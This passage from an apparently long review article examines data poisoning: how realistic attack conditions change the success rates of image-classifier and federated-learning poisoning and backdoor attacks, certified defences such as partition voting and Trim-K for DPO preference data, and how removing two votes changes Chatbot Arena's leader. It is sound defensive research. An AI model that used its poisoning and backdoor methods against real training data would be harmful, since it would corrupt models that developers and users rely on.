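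### Reducing the advantage

The easiest remedy is to report what information each method received. Zhu and colleagues recommend that researchers report how they chose settings, how much clean data this required, and how many clean examples would give the same accuracy if used directly for training. For methods that take ε as an input, researchers can also report results with incorrect values of ε. *Co-teaching* (2018) did this on MNIST, with values from 0.5 to 1.5 times the true rate.

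Experimenters can also choose settings on data with the same corruption as the training set, and use clean labels only for the final score. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) tunes its classifiers on a noisy validation set, on the grounds that a defender typically has nothing else. For crowd-labelled data, Herde and colleagues recommend validating against the majority vote, or choosing the settings with the best average rank across several measures. None of these methods handles an attack that affects the training and validation data in the same way.

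A defender can also pay experts to check a random sample of labels. If they check 400 and find 100 wrong, the estimated error rate is 25%, with a margin of about 4 points either way. If a model's measured accuracy is 70%, its true accuracy could be anywhere from 84% to 98% because of this margin alone. Scoring the model on the 400 verified labels is more precise, with a margin of about 3 points for a model that is right 90% of the time.

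Measuring the error rate requires reviewing a random sample of labels. Reviewing only the labels that an algorithm flags finds more errors for the same money (on ImageNet, flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to be mislabelled), but it doesn't count the errors among the unflagged labels.

An audit of this size is much less useful against a small attack. If an attacker corrupts 0.1% of the records, a random sample of 400 has a 67% chance of containing no corrupted records.

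## What happens when attack conditions are made realistic

An experimenter who simulates an attack also chooses which network it targets, how that network is trained and on how much data, and how often the attacker takes part. Researchers who propose an attack tend to test it under conditions where it works. A few others have tested the same attacks under different conditions.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) reproduced four attacks on image classifiers roughly as their inventors had tested them, then changed one condition at a time. All four attacks alter training images but leave the labels correct, and their inventors claim that the images still look natural. Feature collision and convex polytope aim to get one particular test image misclassified by altering training images until the network represents them much as it represents that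 image. The other two plant a backdoor, so that the model misclassifies images carrying a small patch. The table gives success rates over 100 trials.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 92% | 88% | 86% | 69% |
| Standard training methods | 51% | 12% | 1% | 11% |
| Widely used network (ResNet-18) | 4% | 88% | 80% | 18% |
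| Smaller changes to the images | 7% | 80% | 10% | 59% |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16% | 100% | 2% | 25% |
| Network unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% | 86% | 2% |

Two entries repeat the original figure because the original set-up already met the condition. "Standard training methods" means the common optimiser SGD and data augmentation, which randomly crops and mirrors the training images. People who train image classifiers use these methods routinely, not as defences, yet they nearly eliminated the clean-label backdoor. For convex polytope, the figure in the "standard training methods" row is 19% in the paper's main text and 12% in its appendix.

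Mirroring the target image had a similar effect. When the test image was a mirror image of the one the attacker had prepared for, feature collision succeeded in only 7% of trials and convex polytope in 40%. This is a serious limitation, because an attacker who wants a camera system to fail to detect a particular car cannot choose the angle of the photograph.

The corruption fraction did not predict success either. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 images to 50,000, which raised the number of poisoned images from 5 to 500. The success rate fell from 100% to 26% for the convex polytope attack and rose from 6% to 92% for the clean-label backdoor attack. A comparison of the two attacks at 1% corruption could therefore strongly favor either one, depending on the size of the dataset.

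Poisoning remained possible under stricter conditions. On two standardised tests, a newer attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% and 100% of trials when the attacker knew the victim's network, but in only about 10% when the attacker did not. Attackers who don't know the network can improve their success rate by preparing feature-collision images against several networks at once. With 50 poisoned images, this raised success against unfamiliar networks from 7% to about 20%.

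Those 50 images were a fifth of the training images in one class. To see whether an attacker could supply that many, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for ten kinds of object. For each kind, the most common source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results. An attacker would therefore need to control more than one popular source or publish many images.

### How many phones an attacker can control

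In federated learning, the most disputed condition is the share of clients the attacker controls. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) ask how large that share could be in a production system such as Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, which learns to predict the next word. They consider only attacks meant to lower overall accuracy.

They start with three choices. The attacker either dictates the updates that a client sends (model poisoning) or only corrupts the client's data. The attacker either can or cannot see the shared model, and either adapts during training or acts once beforehand. Of the eight combinations, they reject six:

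- Anyone who controls a client's updates can also see the model, which rules out two.
- Anyone with that much control has no reason to settle for corrupting data or for acting only once, which rules out three more.
- An attacker who corrupts data without seeing the model has nothing to adapt to, which rules out one.

The remaining attacks are model poisoning by an attacker who sees the model and adapts, and data poisoning by an attacker who cannot see the model and acts only once. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could feasibly compromise up to 0.01% of clients for model poisoning and 0.1% for data poisoning. Earlier experiments typically assumed 20% to 50%. Bi and colleagues set out to be realistic but still allowed 1% and 5%.

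Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of clients would control 250 million phones. Even 0.01% would be 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the paper's price of about $25 each. The attacker would then have to break into their software, hide the intrusion and keep up with changes to the app. A botnet of other people's phones would avoid the purchase, but its owner could probably earn more from stolen passwords or ransomware. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that someone able to control 10% or more of clients, such as an insider at the app's developer, could probably control the server as well.

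These limits are expert judgements based on surveys of the field and discussions at a Google workshop, not on counts of infected phones. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. The limits also assume that the operator already keeps out fake accounts, which would be an attacker's cheapest way to gain clients.

### Plain averaging and simple defences

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested attacks at these shares on systems of 1,000 to 34,000 simulated clients, drawing 25 or 50 clients at random in each round. The table gives the accuracies from the paper's introduction for plain averaging with no defence.

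| Task | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The results section of the same paper gives different losses for FEMNIST, about 5 points from data poisoning and 2 from model poisoning. Either way, the researchers conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice. That conclusion seems too generous, because they argue elsewhere that a fall from 85% to between 78% and 82% would matter to a production service, and two of the losses in the table are larger than that.

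They may also understate the damage, because they record the highest accuracy that the model reaches in any round. Under plain averaging, a model poisoner can send an update so large that, in their words, it "prevents any further learning". With 0.01% of clients compromised and 50 drawn per round, a compromised client is drawn about once in 200 rounds. Training on FEMNIST lasted 500 rounds, so the chance of drawing one at least once was about 92%. The model may have reached its best accuracy before that first happened and been useless afterwards. An operator could keep the best version, but would need trustworthy test data to recognise it and would have to stop learning from users at that point.

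Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to random selection, which leaves most rounds without a compromised client. However, they note that production systems may draw up to 5,000 clients per round. With that many clients per round and the same 0.01% of clients compromised, about 39% of rounds include a compromised client, instead of 0.5%.

Their evidence for simple defences is much stronger. Norm-bounding shortens any update that exceeds a set limit, then averages as usual. Suppose the server draws 50 clients and one sends an update 1,000 times the normal length. Plain averaging moves the model 20 normal lengths in the attacker's direction. Norm-bounding with a limit of one normal length reduces this to a fiftieth of a normal length.

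At the feasible shares of compromised clients, no attack reduced accuracy by more than 1 point against norm-bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Even with 1% of clients compromised, most attacks reduced it by less than 1 point. The researchers designed new attacks for this test, which train a model to make more errors and then scale the update to suit the defence in use. The small losses are therefore more convincing than they would be if the attacks had used only random updates or simple label flips.

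Norm-bounding was slightly weaker over time, losing somewhat under 5 points in a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending harmful updates, while Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost none. But norm-bounding needs far less computation. With 5,000 clients in a round, Multi-Krum has to compare about 12.5 million pairs of updates, whereas norm-bounding measures each update once.

Realistic data can also reduce a defence's accuracy more than a realistic attack does. When clients held different mixes of CIFAR-10 images and nobody attacked, plain averaging and norm-bounding both reached 86.6% accuracy, but Krum, which keeps only one client's update, reached 46.9%.

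For systems that link up to a hundred organisations, such as hospitals or banks, Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated only data poisoning, which had no effect even on plain averaging. They dismiss model poisoning in these systems because an attacker would have to break into professionally maintained systems and stay inside them. This is a reasonable guess about most attackers, but they support it only with argument, and a member organisation that turned hostile would not need to break in.

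### Random selection and unstable backdoors

Shejwalkar and colleagues did not test backdoors, although they note that simple label flipping can plant one even in a defended system. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, test backdoors with a framework called TFLlib. It simulates 100 clients, 1% to 10% of them malicious, and picks ten clients at random each round. The server uses plain averaging.

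Earlier experiments often placed a fixed number of attackers in every round. To show how much this helps the attacker, Chen and colleagues calculate that getting at least four malicious clients into a round with 99% probability requires compromising at least 71 of the 100. If K clients are malicious, the chance that exactly k of them are among the ten drawn is

C(K, k) × C(100 − K, 10 − k) / C(100, 10),

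where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding the chances for four or more gives 98.9% when K is 68 and 99.1% when K is 69, so the right answer is 69. The figure of 71 would be correct if the server could draw the same client twice in one round.

The error hardly matters, but requiring four malicious clients in almost every round is demanding. With ten malicious clients, the chance of four or more in a round is 0.8%, while the chance of at least one is 67%. Even an attacker with a single client can expect to take part in 50 of 500 rounds.

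Chen and colleagues also put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, but this is the chance that one particular client is selected five times in a row (0.1⁵). An attacker with ten clients has about a 13% chance of having at least one selected in each of five given rounds. Random selection therefore makes large coordinated attacks rare, but it does not stop an attacker who is willing to wait.

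Many papers report a backdoor's success rate in the final round only. In TFLlib, Chen and colleagues instead average it over the last 10% of rounds, report how much it varies, and track accuracy on ordinary inputs. If the success rate alternates between 90% and 10% over the last 50 of 500 rounds, the final round may give 90%, but the average is 50%, with a standard deviation of 40 points.

They compare an ideal setting, in which all clients are alike, with a practical one. In the practical setting, clients hold different mixes of data, slower devices do less training, and some updates never arrive because of poor connections. The paper gives its values only in graphs, but the pattern is clear from its description:

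| Data | Backdoors in the practical setting |
|---|---|
| Hospital records (Texas100) | One attack, EdgeCase, stayed effective at every share of malicious clients. The other three were much weaker. |
| Shopping records (Purchase100) | One attack, DBA, did well at one share, but accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at the same point. Another, Replace, was largely ineffective. |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) and two text datasets | Several attacks still had high success rates. |

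In the ideal setting, several of these attacks succeeded almost every time on many of the datasets. A test on hospital records under ideal conditions would therefore overstate the danger from most of them. The exception is EdgeCase, which ties the backdoor to unusual inputs that rarely appear in honest clients' data. In the practical setting, adding malicious clients did not always make an attack stronger.

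Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to random selection, small numbers of attackers and mixed clients. But the two settings, as they define them, differ only in the clients' data, devices and connections, so the comparison cannot show how much random selection contributes. They also do not report how they tuned each attack, and an attack that fails under new conditions may only need retuning. TFLlib also includes attacks on overall accuracy, but the paper omits those results as incomplete, so its evidence that earlier tests exaggerated the risk comes only from backdoor attacks.

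Instability is also less reassuring than it sounds, because a backdoor that works in half of the trained versions of a model has an even chance of working in the one the developer releases. The loss of ordinary accuracy is better protection, provided the developer knows what accuracy to expect.

Neither study establishes what share of malicious clients to test. TFLlib's smallest share, one client in 100, is 100 times the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider feasible for model poisoning.

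### Harm without special access

The low estimates of risk depend partly on data poisoning being weaker than model poisoning. A data poisoner can influence the model only through the client's own training software, and some updates cannot result from any data. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases this restriction makes no difference to the final model.

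They study personalised federated learning, in which each user n has a personal model θ_n and everyone shares a global model ρ. Training minimises the sum over all users of

L_n(θ_n, D_n) + R(ρ, θ_n),

where L_n is the error of the user's model on their own data D_n, and R is a penalty for the distance between the personal and global models. Suppose one user could steer the global model to a chosen target by sending false gradients that settle down over time. The theorem guarantees that the same user could instead invent a dataset, run the software honestly, and bring the global model as close to the target as desired.

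The proof shows how an attacker can replace false gradients with invented data. Once the false gradients converge, they affect the global model exactly as some fixed personal model would. The attacker invents examples and labels them as that personal model would. With enough of these examples, honest training reproduces the personal model and therefore has the same effect on the global model.

For example, suppose R is the squared distance, which makes the global model the average of the personal models. Each model is a single number, and 99 honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 0. An attacker who wants to move the global model to 1 needs a personal model at 100, and can get one by submitting many examples labelled to match that value.

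Such labels might be conspicuous, and the theorem sets no upper limit on how many examples the attacker needs. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that capping the amount of data per client was an effective defence, and a cap might block this attack too. But Farhadkhani and colleagues report that their attack needed very little data in experiments. As a remedy, they suggest penalising the distance itself instead of its square. This limits any one user's influence, and in the example the global model would stay at 0, just as a median ignores one extreme value.

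The theorem assumes that L_n is convex, which holds for linear and logistic regression but not for deep networks. It also assumes a constant learning rate and a system in which any user who provides enough consistent data gets the personal model they want, regardless of what other users do. A phone keyboard that trains one shared neural network on a few clients per round does not meet these conditions. A recommender that fits a simple model to each user might come closer.

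The two groups also disagree about fake accounts. Both cite reports that Facebook removed more than five billion of them in 2019. Farhadkhani and colleagues treat this as evidence that attackers can easily supply false data. Shejwalkar and colleagues reply, in effect, that a company with millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before it deploys federated learning. This may be good advice for a phone maker that can verify devices, but it is harder to follow for a website that anyone can join.

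### Attackers who do not communicate

*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) challenges the assumption that attackers need to coordinate. In most model-poisoning attacks, compromised clients share information to coordinate a harmful update. That requires a communication network, which is expensive to run and may expose the attack.

In XFED, each compromised client works alone and needs no information about the other clients or the server's defence. It trains honestly, then adds a push in the opposite direction. The size of the push is the typical change in the global model from round to round, plus four times the typical deviation from that change. As training settles, honest clients' models should differ from one another about as much as successive global models do, so a push of this size is hard to distinguish from normal variation.

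On handwritten digits, with 20% of clients compromised, XFED lowered accuracy by the following amounts from about 95%:

| Server's rule | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 81.4 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 |
| Median | 12.2 |
| FLTrust | 7.4 |

SignGuard, a newer defence than the median, gave almost no protection. FLTrust did best because the server compares each update with one it computes from a small trusted dataset. Mouri and colleagues object that a federated server is not supposed to hold client data, and a defender may not have trustworthy data.

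XFED removes the need for compromised phones to coordinate, but an attacker must still compromise them. By default, it assumes that 20% of clients are compromised, which is 2,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider feasible for model poisoning. Mouri and colleagues also simulated a system with 50,000 clients, drawing 500 per round. At 20%, an average round includes 100 attackers. At 0.01%, only five clients would be compromised, and one would appear about once in 20 rounds. Mouri and colleagues varied the share from 1% to 30% on the digits, but even 1% is far above the disputed limit. The defences they list do not include norm-bounding on its own, the method that Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend.

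The two papers also measure damage differently. Mouri and colleagues average accuracy over the last 10% of rounds, while Shejwalkar and colleagues use accuracy in the best round. An attack that ruined a model halfway through training would sharply lower the first measure but might barely change the second.

### Evidence from real attacks

Records of real attacks could show which of these conditions are realistic, but they are scarce. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by Kumar and colleagues in which 28 organisations feared poisoning significantly more than other attacks on machine learning. But a survey of fears does not show how often attacks happen or how many records an attacker typically controls.

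Researchers who have looked for attacks have mostly found none, including Carlini and colleagues, who searched for abused domains, and Chatbot Arena's operators. Fake reviews are much better documented. Attackers can buy them through a marketplace without model access or computation, so a lack of money or willing people probably limits them more than a lack of technical knowledge. Most of these attackers presumably want to persuade shoppers, though, and may not care what a recommender learns from the reviews.

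For federated learning, Mouri and colleagues point to malware such as Triada and Joker, which ran on phones without their owners' knowledge. These cases make large-scale infection plausible, but the malware did not attack federated learning. If companies published the share of phones in training that fail a security inspection, researchers could use it to check the 0.01% limit.

The lack of recorded attacks is only weak evidence that none have occurred. If a dataset has a 10% chance of containing an attack, and a search would find that attack one time in five, a search that finds nothing lowers the chance only to about 8%. A small loss of accuracy is especially easy to miss. As Shejwalkar and colleagues point out, an operator whose model reaches 80% accuracy may have no way of knowing that it would have reached 85% without an attack. The attacks that are discovered are therefore likely to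 be cruder than those that stay hidden, and experimenters who copied only recorded attacks would probably underestimate attackers' skill.

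## Bounds that cover every attack of a given size

Since past attacks are a poor guide to what a skilled attacker might do, some researchers try to prove a limit on the damage that any attack up to a given size can cause. Such a proof, called a certificate, gives an upper bound on the worst-case damage, whereas testing particular attacks gives only a lower bound.

Some certificates, including Steinhardt and colleagues', bound a model's average error and assume that the test data resemble the clean training data. Others apply to a single test image and guarantee that the model's prediction for it will stay the same after up to a certain number of changes to the training data.

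### Models that share no data

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into k parts, trains a separate model on each part, and classifies a new image by a vote among the models. A fixed formula assigns each record to a part using only the record itself. For images, the formula starts from the sum of the pixel values. An attacker who adds or deletes one record therefore changes only one part, and at most one vote. The method also fixes the order of the data and the random seeds, because otherwise the same part could produce different models.

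Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 for "cat" over "dog". Each vote that the attacker turns narrows the gap by two, so 20 changes can produce a 50–50 tie. The method numbers the classes and gives a tie to the one with the lower number. If that is "cat", the prediction survives any 20 insertions or deletions. If it is "dog", the certificate covers only 19. In general, it covers

(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2 changes, rounded down,

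where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Replacing a record counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

Levine and Feizi also give a version for attackers who can only flip labels. Such attackers can't alter the images, so a network can first learn features from all the images without using labels. Each of the k models then learns from those features and the labels in its own part of the data. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images.

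| Permitted changes | Models | Accuracy without attack | Changes that at least half of test images withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions and deletions | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Insertions and deletions | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Insertions and deletions | 1,000 | 44.5% | None |
| Label flips | 50 | 90.9% | 25 |
| Label flips | 250 | 90.3% | 124 |
| Label flips | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |

An image counts only if the vote is both correct and certified. The third row has no figure because fewer than half of its images are classified correctly, even without an attack.

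Protection against insertions and deletions lowers accuracy. Nine records are only 0.018% of the data, yet accuracy was 70.2%, far below the 92.9% from ordinary training in the earlier CIFAR-10 experiments, although those used a different network. With 50 parts, each model trains on only about 1,000 images. Using more models raises the largest possible certificate, k/2, but makes each model less accurate, which reduces the margin of the vote. Handwritten digits are easier to learn from a few examples. With 3,000 models trained on about 20 digits each, accuracy was 93.4%, and predictions for half of the test images were guaranteed to withstand 509 insertions or deletions.

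The certificates in the table treat each test image separately, as if the attacker could choose a new set of records for every image, but a real attacker has to choose one set for all of them. Suppose five models classify three images, and each image gets three correct votes and two wrong ones. Models 1, 2 and 3 are right about the first image, models 3, 4 and 5 about the second, and models 1, 2 and 4 about the third. One change can overturn any of the three predictions, so none is certified against even one change. But no single model is right about all three images, so one change can overturn at most two of them. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) uses this kind of joint bound, called a collective certificate, and extends partition-based guarantees to models that generate text.

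Voting also protects against backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee covers images carrying the attacker's pattern, provided the pattern would not fool models trained without poisoned data.

It is not clear how much better certified defences could get. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens the guarantee by using each record in several models, in a fixed pattern. However, if a learner needs n records to be accurate, N records can train only N/n accurate models on separate parts, and an attacker has to poison the data of at most about half of them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on robustness. If it is true, splitting the data and training the most data-efficient learner on each part is already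 within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Counting the flips each model can withstand

Levine and Feizi's certificate assumes that one bad record is enough to change a model's vote. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) instead calculate how many label flips it takes to move each model's vote to each of the other classes. They then find the combination of vote changes that would alter the result with the fewest label flips.

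This can make a large difference when there are few models. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 and the winner would also win a tie. The older certificate covers three flips. If it takes 20 flips to change the vote of any one of the eight models, an attacker needs 80 flips to change the four votes required, so the new certificate covers 79.

With strongly regularised models on CIFAR-10, the median certificate was 219 flips for 10 models and 173 for 1,000. On handwritten digits, it was 356 for 12 models and 82 for 1,200. These medians include only correctly classified images, so they are not comparable with the table above. For a single model trained on all the CIFAR-10 data, some correct predictions had certificates of up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. The older certificate cannot exceed 500 flips with 1,000 voting models. Splitting the data into very many parts may therefore have been necessary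 mainly because the older proof assumed so little robustness in each model.

The new calculation is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and its error for a real network shrinks as the network gets wider. The CIFAR-10 model was also very simple, with one hidden layer and no non-linear step, although it used features that a deeper network had learned without labels. Mohgaonkar and colleagues also tested ordinary finite networks, certifying each one with a looser method.

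### A bound for preference data

One defence in the preference-flip experiments described earlier removed the pairs with the largest v, the difference between the features of the two responses. Yang and colleagues call it Trim-K and prove an upper bound on its error for any attack that flips at most K pairs.

They give each pair an impact score, which is the amount by which flipping it would change its gradient. In their log-linear model, the score is the length of v multiplied by DPO's penalty weight. Flipping a pair reverses the direction of v but not its length, so a defender can calculate the scores correctly from corrupted data. Trim-K removes the K pairs with the highest scores. Let N be the number of pairs, S the sum of the K highest scores, and δ the next highest. The gradient of Trim-K on the attacked data then differs from that of ordinary DPO on the full clean data by at most

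(Kδ + S)/N + Kδ/(N − K).

The first term bounds the harm from discarding good data, which can occur even without an attack. The discarded pairs no longer contribute to the gradient, and the remaining pairs count for slightly more. The second term bounds the harm from flips among the remaining pairs. At most K flips remain, each changes the sum of the gradients by at most δ, and training averages over N − K pairs.

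With N = 1,000, K = 50, S = 50 and δ = 0.5, the first term is 0.075 and the second is about 0.026, for a total of about 0.101. Without a defence, K flips can change the average gradient by at most S/N, which is 0.05. The proven limit is therefore about twice as large with the defence as without it. No other values would make it smaller with the defence, because the formula for Trim-K is S/N plus two terms that cannot be negative.

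Both figures are upper limits, and the true errors may be much smaller, so they do not show that trimming is harmful. A sharper form of the theorem replaces the first term with the actual effect of trimming on the clean gradient. If the discarded pairs have nearly the same average gradient as the rest, that effect is close to zero and the limit falls to about 0.026, lower than the limit with no defence. But a defender cannot calculate the effect without the clean labels.

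A second theorem limits the distance between the trained models to the gradient error divided by a measure of how sharply the training objective curves. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can be small, which makes the limit large, and that the theorem cannot be used to rank methods or predict which will do best against a particular attack. A further step limits the divergence between two models to half the squared distance between them. Under the targeted attack BMP-A, ordinary DPO ended 30.7 units from the clean model, so this step alone gives a limit of about 471, compared with a measured divergence of 0.289.

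### Trim-K in experiments

The experiments show the two sources of error more clearly than the bound does. When the attacker flipped exactly the pairs that Trim-K removes, the divergence from the clean model was 0.018, the same as when Trim-K ran on clean data with the same K. All the remaining error therefore came from discarding good pairs. A softer version, which gives less weight to the pairs Trim-K would remove, had a divergence of 0.007 on clean data but 0.064 under the attack.

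Trim-K helped against BMP-A only when combined with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The divergence was 0.335 with Trim-K alone, 0.130 with the penalty alone and 0.118 with both. To check whether the impact scores mattered, the researchers kept the penalty but removed the same number of pairs at random. Removing high-impact pairs worked better against both targeted attacks, but random removal worked better on clean data and against random flips.

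The guarantee requires K to be at least as large as the number of flipped pairs, which a defender seldom knows. Yang and colleagues tested wrong values of K on three datasets, each with 6,000 training pairs, 20% of them flipped by BMP-A. The defender's assumed share of flipped pairs ranged from 0% to 32%. The table gives the divergence from the clean model, averaged over three runs. These values are not comparable with those above because they are based on two responses per prompt instead of 100.

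| Dataset | No defence | Trim-K at 32% | Penalty only | Penalty and Trim-K at 32% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit responses | 0.074 | 0.089 | 0.039 | 0.036 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.082 | 0.110 | 0.064 | 0.063 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.048 | 0.060 | 0.030 | 0.029 |

At 32%, the assumed budget is larger than the true one, so the gradient bound applies. Trim-K alone still did worse than no defence on every dataset. Trimming helped a little when combined with the penalty, but most of the improvement came from the penalty.

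The researchers also chose K by comparing each result with the clean model, which a real defender could not do. For Trim-K alone, removing nothing worked best in eight of nine runs. Across all four versions of the defence, only 15 of the 36 chosen values of K were at least as large as the true 20%. The K that works best is therefore often too small for the guarantee to apply.

For small attacks, the penalty did more harm than the attack. With 5% of the Reddit pairs flipped, the divergence was 0.015 for ordinary DPO and 0.030 with the penalty, with or without Trim-K.

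All of the proofs depend on the log-linear assumption. In a neural network, impact scores calculated at the start of training become outdated. The second theorem also needs an objective with a single minimum, which neural networks generally lack. A small test with a non-linear model gave encouraging results, though no theorem covers them. With 30% of pairs flipped, the divergence was 0.141 with the penalty alone and 0.115 with Trim-K added. Recalculating the scores every 500 steps reduced it further to 0.106.

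### Removing records instead of adding them

Researchers can also look for a few existing records whose removal would change a conclusion, without adding false data or assuming that the dataset is clean. Suppose an attacker's only change to a log was to add at most K false votes. Removing those votes would recover the honest log, so if no removal of up to K votes changes the leader, the attacker cannot have decided who leads.

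*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models, because trying every possible removal would take far too long. It then removes the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead and recalculates the ratings to confirm that the order has changed.

Removing two votes from a Chatbot Arena log of 57,477 human votes was enough to change the leader. In both votes, the same leading version of GPT-4 had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed the top five. Changing the ranking on MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, required removing far more votes, 92 of 3,355 (2.7%).

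Other rankings can be fragile in the same way. In a record of 109,892 basketball games, removing 17 changed which team ranked first. The two votes in the language model ranking may have been honest votes from people with unusual tastes, but anyone relying on that ranking should know that two votes decided it.

A confirmed change proves that a ranking is fragile, but the search relies on estimates and can miss some sets of votes. Finding nothing is therefore evidence of stability but not a certificate. It leaves the question about added votes open, because an attacker might have added a set that the search missed.

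### What the bounds assume

Every bound in this section holds only up to a budget, the number of records the attacker is assumed to control. A certificate for nine insertions does not cover ten, and an attacker who can open nine accounts can usually open a tenth. A defender can calculate how many predictions remain certified at each budget, but still has to judge how many records an attacker could control.

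The bounds also depend on which changes the attacker is allowed to make. On CIFAR-10, restricting the attacker to label flips raised the best median certificate from 9 changes to 392. The larger certificate is useful only if the images are trustworthy. An attacker who contributes images could affect the features that all the models share, and the certificate would no longer apply. Trim-K has a similar limit, since its proof covers flips of existing pairs but not new pairs that an attacker writes.

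Each bound compares the result with a reference dataset. For voting models, this is the original data, which the defender does not need to have. If an attacker made no more changes than the certificate allows, the original data would have led to the same prediction. But the original data may also have contained errors. If 70 of 100 models call a cat a dog because of labelling mistakes in that data, the wrong answer gets the same certificate as a correct answer with the same votes.

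For preference data, the reference is a model trained on the original labels. A method that corrected the errors already present in HH-RLHF would move the trained model away from this reference, so the improvement would appear as damage in the divergence that Yang and colleagues measure.
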